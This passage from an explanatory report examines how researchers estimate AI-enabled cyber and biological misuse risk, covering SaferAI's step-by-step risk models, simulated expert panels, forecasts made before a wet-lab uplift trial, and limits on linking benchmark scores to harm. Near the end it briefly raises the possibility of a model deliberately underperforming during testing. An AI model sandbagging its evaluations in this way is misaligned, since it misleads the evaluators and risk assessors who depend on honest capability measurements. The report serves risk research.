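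Better organisation would have removed some of the study's weaknesses. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each task and make a first estimate. They saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each one. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve the task once or reliably. But more time wouldn't necessarily have settled the disagreement between the groups about whether this kind of test measures anything relevant to crime. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more capture-the-flag tests won't help, and that researchers should measure the real steps more directly, for instance with uplift trials.

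### A method for whole scenarios

In December 2025 SaferAI published a method that covers an entire attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the steps an attack has to complete, and the damage if it succeeds.
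3. Estimate each of these for attackers without AI, using past incidents and published statistics.
4. Choose the benchmark most relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible yearly damage.

For step 5, experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. A computer then draws random values from those ranges many times to produce the final range. The chance that a whole attack succeeds is a product:

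$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here $s_i$ is success at step $i$, whose probability the experts estimate assuming the previous step worked, and $B$ is the hardest benchmark task the model can solve. Because the probabilities are multiplied, small gains compound quickly. If an attack had five steps and AI raised the chance of success at each from 60% to 70%, the chance of completing all five would more than double, from about 8% to 17%. Errors compound too, so experts who were ten points too optimistic about every step in this example would overestimate the overall chance by about a factor of two.

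SaferAI considered basing the estimates on uplift trials and red-team tests. It judged these more comprehensive than benchmarks, but too expensive and too quickly outdated to supply estimates for every scenario. Trials also can't measure a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas an expert can at least imagine one that solves a harder task.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates, twice. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, assessing one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

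For the other eight, SaferAI simulated experts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same questions five times, each time with a description of a different cybersecurity professional to imitate. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that decrease seems to be an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. This possible artefact is a good reason to follow SaferAI's recommendation against using the exact numbers for decisions.

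### What SaferAI checked

To test whether a human reviewer would notice bad numbers, the researchers falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them all to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about the baseline, though it involved only one person. How much AI adds is more uncertain, and an expert has much less experience to draw on when judging it.

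SaferAI also checked the simulated experts for consistency. The simulated experts distinguished hard Cybench tasks from easy ones, generally estimated more uplift from models that solved harder tasks, and adjusted their answers sensibly when the attacker or the defences changed. When SaferAI described the same models by their results on a second benchmark, BountyBench, instead of Cybench, the uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

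The simulated experts' probability estimates were, on average, within 6% of those from the nine human experts. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model, which is inconsistent with the rules SaferAI had given them. Eight of the nine scenarios depend on these simulated experts, so the estimates of total damage in those scenarios are much less reliable than the estimates for single steps.

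Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, re-ran both SaferAI studies with their own simulated panels. Fritz also co-authored the nine-scenario study, so this isn't a fully independent check. On the pilot's question, the average gap between the two human groups was 16.6 percentage points, well above the 5 to 10 points of uplift that the pilot attributed to models of its time. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of Group A, closer than the two human groups were to each other, but this doesn't show that Group A was right.

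They also ran a test with known answers, in which they hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. With the two strongest models, the panels' predictions were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. This shows that the panels can predict one benchmark score from others, but not whether they can predict what a score means for crime.

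The re-run was more useful for explaining why estimates differed. In the ransomware scenario, the instructions stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was about the $550,000 figure. Once Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They also found that the answers varied more with the underlying model than with the expert it imitated, so five simulated experts running on one model are a poor substitute for five people.

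None of this compares an estimate with a measured harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and Lorenz and Fritz write that such tests can't give final proof. SaferAI had not yet compared its models with records of real incidents when it wrote its summary. It did make at least one prediction that others could check. Once models solve all of BountyBench, it expects attackers of one type to carry out noticeably more ransomware attacks that both lock and steal files. Even if those attacks increased, the cause would be hard to establish, because models would keep improving while investigators gathered the data.

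### Whether to break the question up at all

In the comments on SaferAI's summary, one critic argued that it would be better to show experts everything known about a model and ask directly how much damage it would do. Attackers try more often when attacks are profitable, and defenders spend more when they are losing money. An expert estimating total damage can take both into account, but SaferAI's models treat the quantities as independent and hold defences constant. The critic also disputed the claim that narrow questions are better because experts agree on them more easily. If experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and the method doesn't show that disagreement.

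SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It cited older studies in which breaking a question up produced better estimates. It added that a single total wouldn't show which step AI helps with most, which defenders want to know. SaferAI accepted that its static models were probably the biggest drawback. It said it would like to collect and compare both kinds of estimate but lacked the time and money.

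The critic seems right about the total, because in most of SaferAI's scenarios it depends heavily on the number of attacks and the damage per attack, and both depend on how attackers and defenders react. SaferAI has the better case on individual steps, which someone could in principle test in a trial.

### Forecasts made before the Active Site trial

People have had one good opportunity to compare predictions of uplift with a measured result. While Active Site's trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their forecasts.

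| | Internet alone | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The last two columns compare medians, so they only roughly describe what a typical forecaster expected AI to add.

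Almost everyone overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. The superforecasters' estimates were closest to the two actual success rates and the virologists' were furthest away, though the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. But the virologists expected the smallest proportional gain from AI. Their largest error was overestimating how many novices could do the work unaided, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard it once was.

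How badly the forecasters misjudged AI depends on whether its effect is measured in extra successes or as a multiple of the success rate. The interval that Hong and colleagues reported allows for at most about 7 extra successes per 100 people, fewer than any of the three medians implied, so the trial shows that the forecasters expected too many. But the interval also allows for AI having multiplied the success rate by up to 2.6, more than any of the medians implied, so the trial can't rule out the doubling that many of the forecasters had in mind.

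This was only a loose test of whether people can predict uplift from benchmark scores, because the forecasters could use anything they knew about the models or about beginners. Still, the high scores were a main reason to expect a large effect. One result can't show whether people usually overestimate uplift, but it is a reason to treat SaferAI's estimates with caution, since they depend on the same kind of judgement.

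### From uplift to the risk of an epidemic

To examine the next link, from uplift to harm, Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

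The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for an outbreak rose to 0.7% if 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks. They evidently expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to increase the danger by much less than a factor of five. That is reasonable, since laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs and the forecast also included accidents.

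An earlier study linked test scores directly to harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The forecast was for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

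Experts in that study raised their risk estimates more in response to a high test score than forecasters in the other study did in response to a fivefold uplift among novices. The studies asked different people different questions, and the forecasters already knew that high scores hadn't produced a clear effect in 2025. But if the difference is real, people may have been reading more danger into test scores than they would into direct measurements of uplift.

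A repeat of the trial may be the next test. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because they predate the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, which found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants.

### Using trials to check benchmarks

Two other approaches use measured results. METR proposes twice-yearly trials, each of which would check whether benchmark scores still indicate what people assume they do. METR also found it useful to have predictions recorded beforehand, because they show how much a result should change people's minds.

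Each trial would add one capability score paired with one uplift result, or a few such pairs if participants used different models separately. At two trials a year, collecting five pairs would take about two years. Models often beat new biology benchmarks within months, so by the fifth trial, the benchmark used in the first might no longer distinguish between models. Trial and benchmark results can also differ because a trial measures the user as well as the model. If they differ, the benchmark might be misleading, or people might not have learned to use the model yet.

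A cheaper approach is to run old trial tasks on new models without human participants. RAND gave an AI agent the hacking exercises that participants in its earlier trial had mostly failed to finish. The existing human results make the agent's score easier to interpret than a score on a new benchmark. In biology, SecureBio and RAND similarly checked whether newer models gave the same bad advice as older ones.

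These re-runs show how the models have changed on the same task. They come close to measuring uplift in RAND's exercises, where the agent did nearly all the work, but better laboratory advice doesn't show how many more people would succeed.

### Obstacles to a reliable link

SaferAI picked Cybench and BountyBench partly because models were still far from solving them, but leading models' Cybench scores rose from about 20% in early 2025 to more than 50% by October. If David Slater of Armadin is right that the company's agents have since beaten every public cyber benchmark, models have reached the highest level that SaferAI asked about. SaferAI's estimates can't distinguish a model that just manages the hardest task from one that is far stronger.

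Harm may also jump suddenly as capability scores rise. Many of the simulated experts' explanations mentioned narrow bottlenecks and said that attackers' abilities would increase greatly once AI got past them. Suppose an attack has three steps that each succeed 90% of the time and one that succeeds 2% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 1.5% of the time. Perfecting the three easy steps raises that only to 2%, but raising the hard step to 50% takes it to 36%. Someone who had fitted a smooth curve to models that improved only the easy steps would have expected almost no danger from the next model, even if it improved the hard step. The DNA task in Active Site's trial may have contained such a bottleneck, since choosing the wrong inputs stopped many participants.

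A link between capability scores and harm in one field may not hold in another. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for tricking people into giving up passwords, so it used the same two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, for those steps. Even within hacking, the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks come from real software. In biology, AI helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. SaferAI believes its method would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but it had tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

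The link between capability scores and harm also changes with safeguards and users. SaferAI's estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, so they describe the danger from a protected model only if its safeguards fail. They also assume that testers measured the model properly. If testers used it badly, or the model deliberately underperformed, the estimates for every scenario would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this error would outweigh all the others in the risk model if SaferAI included it. A link established with the users of 2025 would also become less accurate as people got better at working with AI, even for the same model.

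There is no data on the most severe harms to fit a model to. SaferAI's method also probably underestimates these harms, because it relies on estimates of average damage, and people find it hard to account for rare disasters in an average. As the methodology paper points out, the absence of recent biological attacks puts some upper limit on the risk without AI, but that limit is too high to be useful. The experts estimated a 1.5% annual risk of a major epidemic with more capable models, and ruling out even that level of risk with 95% confidence would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.
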